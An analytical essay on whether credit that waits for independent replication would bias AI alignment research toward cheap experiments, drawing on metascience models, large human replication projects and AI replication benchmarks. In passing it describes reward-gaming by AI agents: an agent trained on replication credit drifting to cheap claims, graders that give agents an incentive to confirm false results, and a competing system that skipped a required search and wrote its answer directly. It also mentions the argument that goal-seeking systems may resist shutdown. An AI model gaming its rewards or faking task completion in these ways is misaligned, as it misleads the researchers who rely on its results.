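# Does credit for replicated results push research toward cheap claims? The case of AI alignment

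## What it means to make credit depend on replication

Replication-dependent credit is a rule under which a researcher receives no money, publication or reputation for a finding until someone independent has tested it again and got the same result. Psychologists and biomedical researchers have argued over versions of the rule for more than a decade, and a chemistry journal already uses one. More recently, people who design institutions for AI agents that do research have taken it up.

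Credit steers research because it decides hiring, promotion and grants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) therefore describes it as the currency of science, though never its purpose. An AI agent has no career to protect, but its operator can still reward it with money or computing time, or keep a reputation score for it. An agent built to collect such rewards will presumably choose its projects with them in mind.

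### Claims, reproductions and replications

A claim is what a piece of research states as its finding. Suppose a team trains two small language models, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without its duplicate documents, and reports that removing the duplicates cut errors on a test from 12 per cent to 10. The claim is that removing duplicates makes a model of this kind more accurate.

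Reproduction means recomputing a reported result from the original data and code. In the example, an outsider downloads the team's files, runs them and checks whether they produce the same 12 and 10. If the reproduction fails, the reported score "does not reappear when the code is re-run" (Google Research's *Science One Framework*).

Replication is a new test of the claim by independent researchers who produce their own data or runs. In this example, another laboratory would collect its own text, train its own pair of models and check whether the gap appears again. Replication and rerunning the original code detect different errors. Training starts from random numbers, so the whole two-point gain may have come from a lucky start. Rerunning the same code from the same start would give the same gain, but models trained from new random numbers probably would not.

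Replications also differ in how closely they follow the original. In *Scientific Utopia*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) distinguish direct replication, which keeps the original conditions as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which deliberately changes how the researchers manipulate or measure things. They warn against accepting conceptual replication as a substitute, because people count a success as support for the original but dismiss a failure as a test of something else. A rule that gives credit for replication would therefore have to rely mostly on direct replications, which tend to be expensive when the original study was expensive.

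### The rule as a sequence

In its strict form the rule has four steps.

1. A researcher, human or machine, files a claim with enough detail for somebody else to test it.
2. The journal, funder or market that hands out credit withholds it.
3. An independent party tests the claim again.
4. If the result comes back, the claimant receives the credit. If it does not, the claimant gets nothing.

Sometimes nobody carries out step 3, because the test costs too much or only the original laboratory has the model. An untested claim then earns the same credit as a refuted one, so the expected reward depends on how likely someone is to test the claim as well as on whether it is true.

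The chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses* has published checked recipes for making organic compounds since 1921. It accepts an article only after a member of its board of editors has successfully repeated each reaction at least twice in the editor's own laboratory. According to *Instructions for Authors* (Danheiser, 2025), at least one run must match the author's scale exactly, the yield should generally be no more than about 5 per cent below the author's, and the journal prints the yields that the checkers obtained. The journal now credits the people who repeat the work as "Checking Authors".

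Danheiser also sets a price limit. The editors generally do not accept a procedure for checking if any one reactant costs more than $500 for a full-scale run, and they expect any unusual equipment to cost no more than that. The limit is sensible for a collection of recipes that an ordinary laboratory should be able to follow. Chemists with more expensive reactions can publish in other journals, so the limit is not evidence that chemistry as a whole neglects expensive work. But the replication rule did come with a cost filter here, and the filter is applied before anyone checks whether the chemistry is right.

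*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical market with something close to this rule. In it, AI agents earn royalties on their findings. When a new finding begins to earn royalties, a smart contract (a program that releases payments once set conditions are met) would hold part of the money in escrow and offer a bounty to an independent laboratory to test the result. The agent would receive the held money only after the laboratory replicated the result. If the replication failed, the system would notify everyone whose work builds on the finding. Because an agent and its tester could agree to confirm a false result and split the payout, the design assigns testers at random and doesn't tell them whose claim they are testing.

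This is a partial version of the rule, because the agent keeps the rest of its royalties in the meantime. Discussing markets for scientific ideas more generally, Tomašev and colleagues also concede that standard market mechanisms heavily favour short-term, easily verified milestones, and that decades may pass before a theoretical breakthrough can be tested empirically.

A milder design comes from Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, a plan for a publishing platform on which AI agents post papers and review one another. Each paper gets a score between 0 and 1:

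score = 0.4 × confidence in the claims + 0.35 × replication record + 0.25 × completeness of the recorded reasoning

The replication record is the share of replication attempts that succeeded, with more weight for attempts that stay close to the original method. It contributes at most 0.35 points to a paper's score. A paper nobody has tried to replicate gets a neutral record of 0.5, which contributes 0.175 points. The strict rule would instead give it zero, the same as a paper that failed every attempt. Dogah has not yet tuned the weights against data and reports no empirical results, and the escrow scheme is also only a design, so neither provides evidence on how AI agents would respond.

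### Why people want such a rule

Published findings often fail when they are tested again. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that only about half of 164 papers in those fields replicated. Nosek and colleagues cite a lower rate in medicine, where the drug company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark studies in basic cancer research and confirmed six. Some of the papers that failed had led to hundreds of further publications, none of which had seriously tested the original finding. Amgen had a reason to check, since a company that develops a treatment based on a false finding loses its investment. Nosek and colleagues argue that academics lose very little when they turn out to be wrong.

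Motyl and Nosek trace the problem to journals, which reward novelty and positive results, and illustrate it with a study of their own. They had asked 1,979 people of varying politics to match the shade of grey in which a word appeared. Moderates did better than people on the far left and far right (p = .01), which suggested that extremists literally see the world in black and white. Before writing it up, they ran the study again with 1,300 people, enough for a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The effect disappeared (p = .59). Nobody had required them to repeat the study, and doing so lost them a paper that would have helped Motyl, who was about to enter the job market.

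They ran the replication partly because they could collect data through a web browser at little cost, and so could not claim to lack the resources. This matters for the rule because, if the study had needed a year of laboratory work, they might well have sent the false result to a journal.

AI has added a problem of volume. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions for the 2027 conference at 60,000. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. The preprint server arXiv, where most of this work first appears, has capped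 the number of papers an individual may submit. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) links the cap to a surge of low-quality AI output.

We cannot tell from submission counts how much of the growth is due to AI. NeurIPS, a third big conference, has somewhat more direct evidence. It ran the 969 position papers submitted to it in 2026 through a detector of AI-written text, and 273 of them (28 per cent) got the highest possible score. But position papers are opinion pieces, and the detector assesses only their prose, so this result does not show how many papers come from agents that ran the research themselves.

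Peer reviewers see only a summary of the research, as Nosek and colleagues point out, and good writing was once at least a weak sign of careful work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that good writing no longer separates strong proposals from weak ones, and that agents have made ideas easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive in most fields. It is much harder to get a result replicated in another laboratory through fluent writing alone, which is the best argument for tying credit to replication. But testing a claim usually takes far more work than reading about it, so the rule would relieve overloaded reviewers only if other people or agents ran the tests.

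### Rewarding replications and requiring them

Nosek and colleagues wanted the incentive to get a result right to compete with the incentive to get it published. They proposed opening each study's data, materials and working record to outsiders, so that researchers would expect scrutiny, and spreading the labour of large replications across many laboratories. To direct effort to results that are influential and still uncertain, they would give each finding a "replication value" based on how often others cite it and how precise the existing evidence is. Their most radical proposal was to make publishing trivially easy, so that researchers would get little credit for publication itself and more for how others judged and used their work.

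None of this withholds credit from a finding until someone has replicated it. Nosek and colleagues considered having journals require replication for every finding, and rejected the idea. They thought the requirement reasonable where data are easy to collect. Elsewhere, a direct replication may be difficult or impossible because it takes too many resources or because the data could be collected only once, and they feared that "requiring replication of everything could stifle risk-taking and innovation". Researchers who needed a replication to publish might avoid challenging ideas. This was a prediction, and they gave no data on what researchers do under such a policy. *Rewarding Replications*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, also encourages replication without requiring it. It recommends that journals publish replications and link them to the original reports, that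 authors cite the two together, and that teachers build replications into their courses.

Mogil and Macleod (2017), in *No publication without confirmation*, came closer to a requirement, but only for animal studies of disease treatments. They proposed a new type of paper in which an independent laboratory tests the central hypothesis under strict conditions before publication. They estimated that this final experiment would need about six times as many animals as usual. In return, the earlier exploratory experiments would no longer each have to reach statistical significance. They expected the scheme to save money overall, since fewer people would follow up weak papers. Despite the title, they asked journals at first only to make room for such papers, and suggested that a requirement might follow.

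*The Replication Engine* (Brodeur and Barbarioli, 2025) proposes using AI agents to check papers when they are submitted to journals. One agent would extract a paper's results, another would run the author's code to see whether it reproduces them, a third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would vary the analysis to see whether the main results still hold. The paper would then carry green, amber or red badges. Brodeur and Barbarioli ask for a $10 million, three-year pilot, which they expect to cover 15,000 papers.

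Editors could still publish a paper with a red badge, so publication would not depend on the outcome. From the third year, however, federal science agencies would require badges before extending a grant or awarding a researcher a new one. Funding would then depend on a check, but despite the plan's name, the check is mostly reproduction, with some tests of robustness, and involves no new data from an independent laboratory. The budget includes $1 million in cloud computing credits, or roughly $67 a paper. That would cover much of the computing needed to rerun economists' regressions, but almost none of what is needed to retrain a large language model.

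### Alignment research under the rule

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Its projects vary enormously in what replicating them would take. In a small experiment, researchers train or examine a model that a university group can handle, for instance to find out whether training the model on flattering answers makes it flatter people in unrelated conversations. A student with a rented graphics processor could replicate many of these experiments. A large training run may test the same question on a model that needs a big computing cluster. In a one-off frontier study, researchers examine a leading model, often unreleased, that only its developer or a few partners can access. A conceptual argument involves no measurement. One example is the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal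 would have some reason to resist shutdown, and it is unclear what replicating that argument would mean.

If credit has to wait for replication, researchers and their agents may crowd into small experiments that others can cheaply repeat, even if the most serious failures appear only in large or unreleased models, or come to light first through argument. This would be an example of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The question is whether the rule would push alignment research towards cheap claims, and whether the field would lose more by it than it gained in reliable results.

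## How the rule changes which project pays best

A researcher with a fixed budget of computing time has to choose what to spend it on. Under the strict form of replication-dependent credit, the return on each option is roughly

expected credit per unit of compute = attempt probability × chance of success × discount for delay × credit per claim ÷ cost of the project

The attempt probability is the chance that anyone tries to replicate the claim, and the chance of success is the chance that an attempt reproduces the result. The discount for delay is below 1 because a confirmation that arrives in three years does little to help someone who needs a job next spring. Credit per claim is the value of one confirmed claim, and the cost is the computing time the original project used.

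In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Each project yields one claim, and each confirmed claim earns one unit of credit. Nobody has measured the relevant probabilities for alignment research, and the figures only show how the terms combine.

| Use of the budget | Claims | Attempt probability | Chance of success | Discount for delay | Expected credit |
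|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small projects of 10 hours each | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 53.2 |
| One large training run | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.036 |
| A conceptual argument that nobody can rerun | 1 | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0 |

The small projects earn about 1,480 times as much as the large run. The argument takes thinking time instead of computing time, but it earns nothing, however good it is or however little time it takes, because its attempt probability is zero.

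Much of the gap between the small projects and the large run would exist without the replication rule. If a journal paid one unit for every published claim, the researcher would get 100 units for the small projects and 1 for the large run. The rule multiplies that ratio by about 15, mostly because other teams are 16 times more likely to try to replicate a small project. Delay adds a little to the increase, and the large run's higher chance of holding up reduces it. The result therefore depends heavily on the guess that other teams try to replicate only one in twenty large runs. If they tried to replicate half, the rule would widen the gap by a factor of only 1.5.

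The example also overstates the advantage of small claims, because a large run may support several claims and the hundredth small result on a topic is usually worth less than the first. Funders could also pay more for expensive claims, but the one in this example would have to be worth about 1,480 small claims to break even, compared with 100 if credit came on publication.

The rule clearly helps when researchers choose between careful and careless work of the same kind. Suppose a careless experiment takes 10 hours and has a 30 per cent chance of replicating, while a careful version takes 20 hours and has a 90 per cent chance. A researcher who is paid per published claim earns 100 units with the careless version and 50 with the careful one. Under the replication rule, with the other terms as in the table, the careful version earns more, at 34.2 units compared with 22.8.

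### The bias towards small studies that already exists

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) works out which research strategy best serves a scientist's career under present incentives. In the model, a scientist divides a limited amount of data collection between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check earlier findings. Journals accept an exploratory study only if its result is statistically significant, and new findings count extra towards the scientist's career.

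With values taken from the biomedical literature, the scientist does best by putting most effort into novelty and running many small studies with a statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 10 to 40 per cent. About half of the published conclusions are then wrong, because small studies miss most real effects while false positives occur at the same 5 per cent rate whatever the sample size. If one hypothesis in five is true and power is 15 per cent, a hundred studies produce on average three true positives and four false ones, and all seven help the scientist's career.

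The incentive to run small studies predates any replication rule, and in this setting the rule would partly counteract it. Higginson and Munafò calculated that if false positives earned the scientist nothing, the best sample size would quadruple. A replication rule would nearly meet that condition, since most false positives disappear when a competent team repeats the study.

But a small study made four times larger is still small. In the invented example, quadrupling the size of the 10-hour projects gives 25 projects of 40 hours each. If their chance of success rose to 0.9, together they would earn 17.1 units, 475 times what the large run earns. The rule could therefore improve small experiments without giving anyone a reason to attempt a large one.

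Higginson and Munafò instead recommend that hiring and promotion panels count more of each researcher's publications and give less weight to striking novelty. Neither change requires anyone to replicate a claim before its author gets credit.

### Cheap claims and safe claims

A claim is cheap if it takes little compute to test and safe if it is likely to hold up. The two don't always go together, since a ten-hour experiment on a wild idea is cheap but risky, and a huge training run that confirms a familiar trend is safe but takes a lot of compute. The large run in the example was the safer project, and it still lost by a wide margin.

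In the formula, higher credit can make up for a lower chance of success. A claim with a 7 per cent chance of earning ten units of credit has the same expected value as one with a 70 per cent chance of earning one unit. A researcher who cared only about average credit would have no reason to prefer the safer claim, but most people who need a steady income do prefer it.

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) explain why the scientific community doesn't correct for this by rewarding risky successes more. In their model, the community sees what researchers publish but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took. A researcher with nothing to publish may have tried something bold or may have been lazy. To get people to work, the community has to reward those who publish more than those who don't, which penalises anyone whose risky project fails. It could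 offset this penalty with very large rewards for major discoveries, but then many researchers would end up with little, and researchers dislike risking their livelihoods.

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with a numerical example in which riskier projects fail more often but produce more valuable results when they succeed. Average output peaks at 0.25 when researchers work at full effort and choose projects that fail half the time. Under the reward scheme that researchers would prefer, output is about 0.203, roughly a fifth lower, because they work less hard and take less risk. Gross and Bergstrom prove that risk-taking falls below the best level when effort affects only the chance of publishing. For the more realistic case, in which effort also affects how good the result is, they give a second numerical example and argue that the pattern should be general, but they don't prove it.

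A replication rule would add to the risk that Gross and Bergstrom describe, because a researcher could succeed, publish and still get no credit if nobody repeats the work. It would also give cautious researchers a further reason to choose cheap projects. Each small project in the example has a 56 per cent chance of earning credit (0.8 × 0.7), so someone who runs a hundred unrelated ones will usually earn credit for between 46 and 66 of them. The large run has a 95.5 per cent chance of earning none. Gross and Bergstrom model researchers who each carry out a single study, so their analysis does not cover spreading risk in this way.

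The bias towards safe claims may be weaker for AI agents because they have no careers to protect and their operators can log what they do. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a community that can see effort can reward everyone who does the work equally, and researchers then take the most productive level of risk even if the community can't see that risk. A log of computing time is an imperfect record of effort, since a processor can run for days without doing anything useful. Better records might still reduce the bias towards safe projects, but the bias towards cheap ones would remain because it doesn't depend on fear of risk.

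### Paying for one task out of several

Researchers also do work that replication can't measure, such as developing a theory or working out which question an experiment should answer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic result about jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

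Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a builder renovating a house to show when the critics are right. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the builder can move hours freely between speed and detail, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the builder puts every hour into speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

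Those assumptions are strong. In a more general version, with one measurable task and one that nobody can measure, the best bonus for the measurable task is positive or negative according to the sign of

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measurable task and the unmeasurable task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasurable task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. If it falls below zero, the employer would do better to discourage the measurable task. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is justified.

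In alignment research, running experiments may give a researcher better ideas for theory, but it also takes time away from theory, and nobody has estimated which effect is larger. Where the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting them into separate jobs, with strong incentives for people whose output is easy to measure and weak ones for the rest. In research, people who run small experiments would get credit that depends on replication, and people who work on theory would get something closer to a salary.

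Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, applies the multitask argument to science. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that propose using AI to judge research by signals a machine can detect, such as whether a result replicates. If such signals decide which work gets attention, we can expect researchers to put more effort into them and less into stronger theory, external validity (whether a finding holds outside the conditions of the study) and choosing the right quantity to estimate, all of which are harder to check. This prediction comes from economic theory, and Hullman doesn't measure any such shift.

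Hullman also argues that replicating is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be true. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably. If test answers have leaked into the training data, a false improvement may replicate every time, because anyone who repeats the experiment with the same materials gets the same inflated score. The "chance of success" in the formula is therefore the chance that a result replicates, not the chance that the claim is correct. An agent rewarded for successful replications would do well with any flawed setup that gives everyone the same wrong result.

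### Drift that nobody intends

The same drift can occur even if researchers don't compare projects and pick the one with the greatest reward, as the argument has so far assumed they do. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat and never adjust their methods to increase their rewards. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, and more effort means fewer studies. At each step, one of the older laboratories closes, and one of the more successful ones founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so their methods spread. Effort eventually falls to the minimum, and most published findings are false.

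They then added replication to the model, on terms that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Careful laboratories could score higher on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and scored highest of all, and new laboratories inherited their methods.

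This doesn't show that replication-dependent credit would fail in the same way. In the simulation, a laboratory is rewarded on publication and penalised later, so a false claim that nobody tests keeps its full reward. Under the strict rule, an untested claim earns nothing, so escaping a test is no advantage. Selection should then favour laboratories whose claims others test and confirm, which encourages careful methods as long as the testers are careful too. But it would equally favour laboratories that happen to work on claims others have the resources to test. A group that spent five years on one large run would earn little credit for it and place few students. Even if nobody decided against large runs, there would be fewer such groups after some academic generations.

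Smaldino and McElreath add that rewarding the number of publications can leave people who want to work on difficult problems without jobs. Like Nosek and colleagues, they worry about fields where replication is hard or impossible, such as those using large clinical samples or historical data.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020) reached a more hopeful result in *The natural selection of good science*. They changed the model so that effort also helped a laboratory choose better hypotheses, for example by working out a theory before running the experiment. In one set of simulations, a laboratory that made no effort picked true hypotheses 1 per cent of the time, and one that made a great deal of effort approached 25 per cent. Effort rose over time and false positives fell close to the lowest rate the methods allowed, without any replication. Laboratories no longer gained by cutting corners, because those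 that neglected theory tested worse hypotheses and had less to publish. When every laboratory got the good hypotheses regardless of effort, standards collapsed as before.

Replication alone did not prevent the collapse in Stewart and Plotkin's model either, but it helped when combined with theory. When methods were somewhat less reliable, theory alone was no longer enough, but making one study in ten a replication shifted the outcome back towards careful work. In all these cases, a field that started with low enough effort would still collapse.

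For alignment, this is reassuring about theory that guides experiments. A laboratory that thinks hard about which small experiments to run should do well under a replication rule, since more of its claims will survive. But theory in this model earns credit only through the positive results it leads to, so an argument that is itself the finding, with no experiment attached, would still earn none.

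Selection also needn't favour safe projects. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the same framework to compare laboratories that take risks with laboratories that don't. Safe projects succeeded 80 per cent of the time and earned one unit per success. When a risky success earned ten units, the two types took over the community equally often, even though risky projects earned only 0.5 units on average, compared with 0.8 for safe ones. This happened because the few risky laboratories that did very well trained a disproportionate share of the next generation. This advantage shrank when students of a successful risk-taker had to start again with a new idea and no better odds than anyone else. A replication rule would weaken it further if the biggest successes were the hardest for outsiders to test, because the exceptional laboratories that spread risk-taking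 would receive no credit.

Automation could speed up this kind of drift. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a community in which authors choose between exploring and writing papers designed to be accepted, and reviewers choose between careful checking and quick surface signals. Each side's shortcut makes the other's more attractive, so the community can settle, without anyone choosing it, into a state that rewards individuals but produces less science. The model's numbers are illustrative. As a remedy, the paper recommends rewarding contributions that someone has independently validated, which is close to the rule discussed here, but its model doesn't cover which contributions an outsider would have the resources to validate.

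Training could have the same effect on a single AI agent. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that it repeats whatever behaviour came before a reward. Suppose they trained a research agent on replication credit with the odds in the invented example. A large run would earn a reward about once in 22 attempts, or once in 22,000 GPU-hours. Small projects would earn more than 1,200 rewards in the same computing time. The agent would probably learn to propose small experiments long before it had tried enough large ones to learn anything about their value.

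## Which claims human and automated replicators can afford to rerun

The invented example rests on a guess that other teams try to replicate 80 per cent of small projects and only 5 per cent of large training runs. The closest evidence on the real shares comes from two large projects in other sciences that tried to replicate published findings and counted those they had to drop. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that test how well AI agents replicate research provide further evidence. Both projects had funding for replication, so they show which claims get dropped even with money available, but not how often scientists try to replicate one another's work unprompted.

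### What two large human projects had to leave out

About half of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences replicated in a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, describes how the programme selected them. Staff drew 3,900 papers from 62 journals by stratified random sampling and made 1,500 of them eligible, without regard to what a replication would cost. Every paper had to report a positive statistical result from data about people or their organisations, which excluded theoretical and qualitative work.

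After that, coordinators circulated spreadsheets listing each study's topic and any special samples, equipment or expertise it needed, and teams chose which studies to replicate. They started replications of 198 papers and completed 164. According to Tyner and colleagues, selection depended mainly on whether a team could do the work with the time and money available.

The programme's records are most detailed for the first phase, which had 600 eligible papers. No team took on 380 of them. Staff later reviewed these 380 and judged that 181 would have been feasible with more capacity. The other 199 faced obstacles harder to overcome than limited capacity. Some studied groups that are hard to recruit, such as prisoners. Others had followed people for longer than the programme would last, relied on records that outsiders struggle to obtain, or concerned a one-time event.

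About a third of the 600 papers were not feasible to replicate, and nearly as many were feasible but nobody took them on. Cheaper labour would mainly help with the second group. Many of the obstacles were access and waiting time, so any estimate of how hard a study is to replicate has to include these as well as money. An alignment study of an unreleased model presents replicators with much the same problem as a study of a one-off event.

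The programme was short of time in its second phase. Researchers picked 25 papers they thought they could finish from 900 more that were eligible, and they finished all 25. Of these, 48 per cent replicated, compared with 49.5 per cent in the first phase. We can't infer from this how often the papers that nobody could test would have replicated. Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why expensive research would replicate more often, less often or equally often.

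The programme also reached some disciplines more than others.

| Discipline | Eligible papers | Replications started | Replications completed | Share started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and health | 369 | 65 | 58 | 17.6% |
| Business | 294 | 46 | 36 | 15.6% |
| Sociology and criminology | 198 | 28 | 18 | 14.1% |
| Economics and finance | 255 | 27 | 24 | 10.6% |
| Political science | 212 | 18 | 15 | 8.5% |
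| Education | 172 | 14 | 13 | 8.1% |

Teams started on about one in ten eligible economics papers, compared with more than one in six in psychology. A psychologist can often repeat an experiment by recruiting new participants, and 81 per cent of the completed psychology replications collected new data. Economists more often analyse existing records, and replicating that work requires an independent dataset on the same question. In the programme's first phase, separate "data finders" had to locate suitable data before an analyst could start. Dependence on unique data or events was a common obstacle to replicating the economics papers that no team took on.

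The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cost. Nearly all the completed sociology replications used existing data too, yet teams started on a larger share of sociology papers than of economics papers. Part of the difference may reflect which researchers were available, since the programme recruited through existing networks, including the Psychological Science Accelerator.

A good replication can also cost more than the original study. The median sample size was 545 in the replications and 206 in the originals, because the replication teams wanted a very high chance of detecting the original effect. Similarly, a machine-learning team multiplies its costs when it repeats an experiment from several random starts.

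The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team published peer-reviewed plans for 87 of the experiments and started 76. The whole process took 197 weeks on average, and the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment.

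Money was only one of the reasons. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors for details. For 61 experiments, the authors gave no useful help or never replied. The team requested key materials, such as cell lines that no supplier sold, for 136 experiments, and the authors offered to share them for 94. Legal paperwork held up one of the offered materials, a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into cells), for more than a year, and the team eventually made its own.

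Other experiments stopped because of technical problems in the laboratory. In one, at least 80 per cent of a population of cancer cells had to express an added gene before the team could put them into mice. The team tried new cells and changes that the original authors suggested, but the share stayed too low. Because costs kept rising, the team gave up without testing the original claim that killing blood-vessel cells derived from the tumour makes the tumour shrink. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, replications of 11 of the 29 papers with published plans were left unfinished, and for four of those the experimental work stopped without any outcome.

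Errington and colleagues don't break completion down by cost, so these figures can't show that the most expensive experiments dropped out first. But cost did influence the choice of experiments. The team considered its resources when picking experiments from each paper, and it later abandoned some viable experiments that were still at an early stage so that it could finish others that were further along.

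Under the strict rule, the scientists behind the 143 uncompleted experiments would have received no credit for them, although the project had not shown any of those results to be wrong. The rule itself might have allowed some of these experiments to be completed, since authors whose credit depended on a replication would have good reason to share their data and answer their email. They could do much less about the cost of the experiment. Errington and colleagues warn, as Nosek and colleagues did in 2012, that researchers may avoid risky and very resource-intensive work if expectations of replicability rise too high, but they don't test this prediction.

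### How benchmarks for AI replicators choose their papers

AI agents could take over much of the labour when an experiment runs entirely on a computer. Benchmarks measure how well they do this, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) explains that these benchmarks differ in how much of the original work the agent receives. CORE-Bench tests reproduction: the agent receives the paper's original code, runs it and answers questions about the paper. In PaperBench and MLReplicate, the agent starts from the paper, and a judge grades the result. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes the PaperBench task as from-scratch replication of leading machine-learning papers. This task is much closer to replication than CORE-Bench's, because the agent has to produce its own runs.

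Computing requirements often decide which papers get into a benchmark. The core set of *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has 30 papers that analyse how language models behave, which is similar to much alignment research. Each paper's main experiments must run within 24 hours on modest hardware, such as an A100 graphics processor, without large-scale training. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on original research instead of replication. It excludes theory, analysis and surveys, papers without public code or data, and experiments that need more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Good results on *ResearchGym* therefore don't show whether an agent can handle compute-heavy experiments or conceptual arguments.

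*RECLAIM* (2026) gives each paper its own computing budget, which is more generous than a fixed ceiling. It contains 100 machine-learning papers, and for each one the agent must recover a single central result, within a stated tolerance, from whatever code and data the authors released. The budget is based on an estimate of the smallest experiment that would reproduce the paper's central claim. Claims that need larger experiments therefore get larger budgets, but the budget covers only that smallest experiment and not the whole study.

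These filters are sensible for comparing several agents on many papers, because every experiment has to be run many times. But developers also train agents on such tasks, and those agents will get most of their practice on claims that are cheap to rerun.

### Replica and Faraday

Falck and colleagues built a training ground of this kind, called Replica, with 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure blanked out and has to recreate the figure by running the experiment. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a powerful graphics processor. Many of the original experiments exceed these limits, so the instructions ask for the most faithful scaled-down version.

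Another AI agent grades the attempt using a marking scheme written for that task. It can inspect and rerun the code, and it gives five scores between 0 and 1: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the figure supports the paper's claim, how faithful the experiment is, how well the attempt uses its computing budget, and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores.

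With this reward, Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two formerly leading models, on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on. It also beat both on 60 per cent of the tasks it had not trained on, which were about AI for other sciences.

Faraday's better attempts kept the part of the experiment that mattered. One paper, for example, tests whether a coding agent that has improved itself through repeated mutation and selection keeps its advantage when it works with other models and programming languages. Faraday ran the evolutionary search and transferred the best agent it found. The competing system wrote an "improved" agent directly instead of running the search, so it never tested whether the search could find anything worth transferring.

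The grades are uncertain. Falck and colleagues compared their judge with a simpler one and paid experts £150 a task to rank attempts on which the two disagreed. The experts agreed with the chosen judge on 63 per cent of the disputed pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.109). They also didn't agree closely with one another. Credit based on such a judge's grades would be open to the same disagreements.

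Two of the five scores also tend to rise when the new result resembles the published one. This is reasonable for Replica because its papers are well regarded, but it gives an agent trained on these scores some incentive to confirm false claims too. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result does not replicate, and agents that report this honestly.

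Every agent they tested scored lower on more recent papers, and papers about language models were among the hardest. They suggest that the agents' training data contain less about recent papers, and that recent experiments use more compute and are harder to scale down. They did not separate the two explanations. If compute is an important cause, automated replicators will have most trouble with the expensive language-model experiments that much alignment research needs.

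Faraday also attempted eight figures at full scale, once each, and did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of them. But the team had chosen figures that it expected to need at most 64 GPU-hours (eight hours on eight B300 processors). That is about one-sixteenth of the compute for the large run in the invented example, so even the full-scale test provides little evidence about large runs.

### What a scaled-down replication can establish

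Suppose the earlier claim about removing duplicate documents came from a very large model, and an agent repeats the experiment with a model a thousandth of the size. If the improvement appears again from several random starts, outsiders learn that removing duplicates can help and that the effect doesn't depend on something peculiar to the laboratory's code, but not whether it helps a large model or by how much.

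A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong, the effect may appear only in large models, or the agent may have made a mistake. Faraday failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound, and they say that its failures should not count against the original research. Simplifying an experiment can also make it uninformative, because a good method and a poor one get the same score on a problem that any method can solve. When Falck and colleagues showed some of Faraday's work to the original authors, one objected that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

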